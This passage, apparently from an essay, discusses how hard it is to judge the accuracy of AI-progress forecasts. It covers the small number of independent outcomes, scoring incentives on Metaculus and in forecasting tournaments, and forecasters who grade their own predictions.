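These correlations are guesses. The mixed surprises in 2025 suggest that the correlation within a period may be fairly low, which supports the first row. But the periods overlap and share the faster trend, so a correlation of zero between them is hard to believe. An estimate of three to eight independent outcomes seems reasonable. Even eight would be far fewer than the 56 needed to distinguish a forecaster who correctly says 80% from one who says 50%.

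Adding more forecasters doesn't make up for having few independent outcomes. The Forecasting Research Institute found no significant correlation between participants' accuracy on the resolved questions in its 2022 tournament and their views on the risk of human extinction and other catastrophes. The tournament had 169 participants, but their AI forecasts were all scored against the same few years of AI progress. If AI had stalled in 2023, different participants would have had the best scores on those questions.

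The State of AI Report, an annual review, has graded 69 of its own forecasts from 2018 to 2025, with 33 hits, 13 partial hits and 23 misses. This record covers more separate years than the panels do, but the forecasts had no stated probabilities, so we can't tell whether 48% full hits is a good result. That rate would be excellent for events considered 20% likely and poor for events considered 90% likely.

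### What were the forecasters rewarded for?

Rewards differed between projects. On Metaculus, forecasters mainly competed for points and standing. *Hurdles of using forecasting as a tool for making sense of AI* argues that the site's scoring encouraged people to answer many questions, leaving them little time to research each one. It adds that scoring individuals often discourages them from sharing information.

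The organisers of the 2022 tournament tried to avoid that second problem. *Results from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* explains that they designed it to reward both accurate forecasts and written arguments that made other people's forecasts more accurate. Someone who knew that AI was advancing quickly therefore had a reason to tell the others.

The survey for 2025 ranked its participants. Epoch AI mentions that the AI researcher Ajeya Cotra came third and the forecaster Peter Wildeford 14th, so at least some participants had their reputations at stake. LEAP's organisers have said they want to identify the most accurate panellists and see what they believe about other topics, which gives panellists a similar reason to care about their scores. Murphy and colleagues found that about half the variation in LEAP's forecasts comes from disagreement between experts, and the other half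 from each expert's own uncertainty. With so much disagreement, some panellists are likely to score well however fast AI progresses.

Todd and the teams behind AI 2027 and the State of AI Report all graded their own forecasts, with their public reputations at stake. Forecasters who grade themselves can flatter their record, for example by choosing which predictions to count and how to average them. Lifland and Kokotajlo at least chose the less flattering average as their headline figure.

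None of these records shows that a reward changed anyone's AI forecasts, because they only compare forecasts with outcomes. To isolate the effect of a reward, we would need to compare people who forecast the same AI questions under different rewards. We can't infer forecasters' motives from the direction of their errors either. A panellist might have reported slow progress in 2025 to stay close to the consensus, as a gamble on finishing first, or because they honestly expected it.
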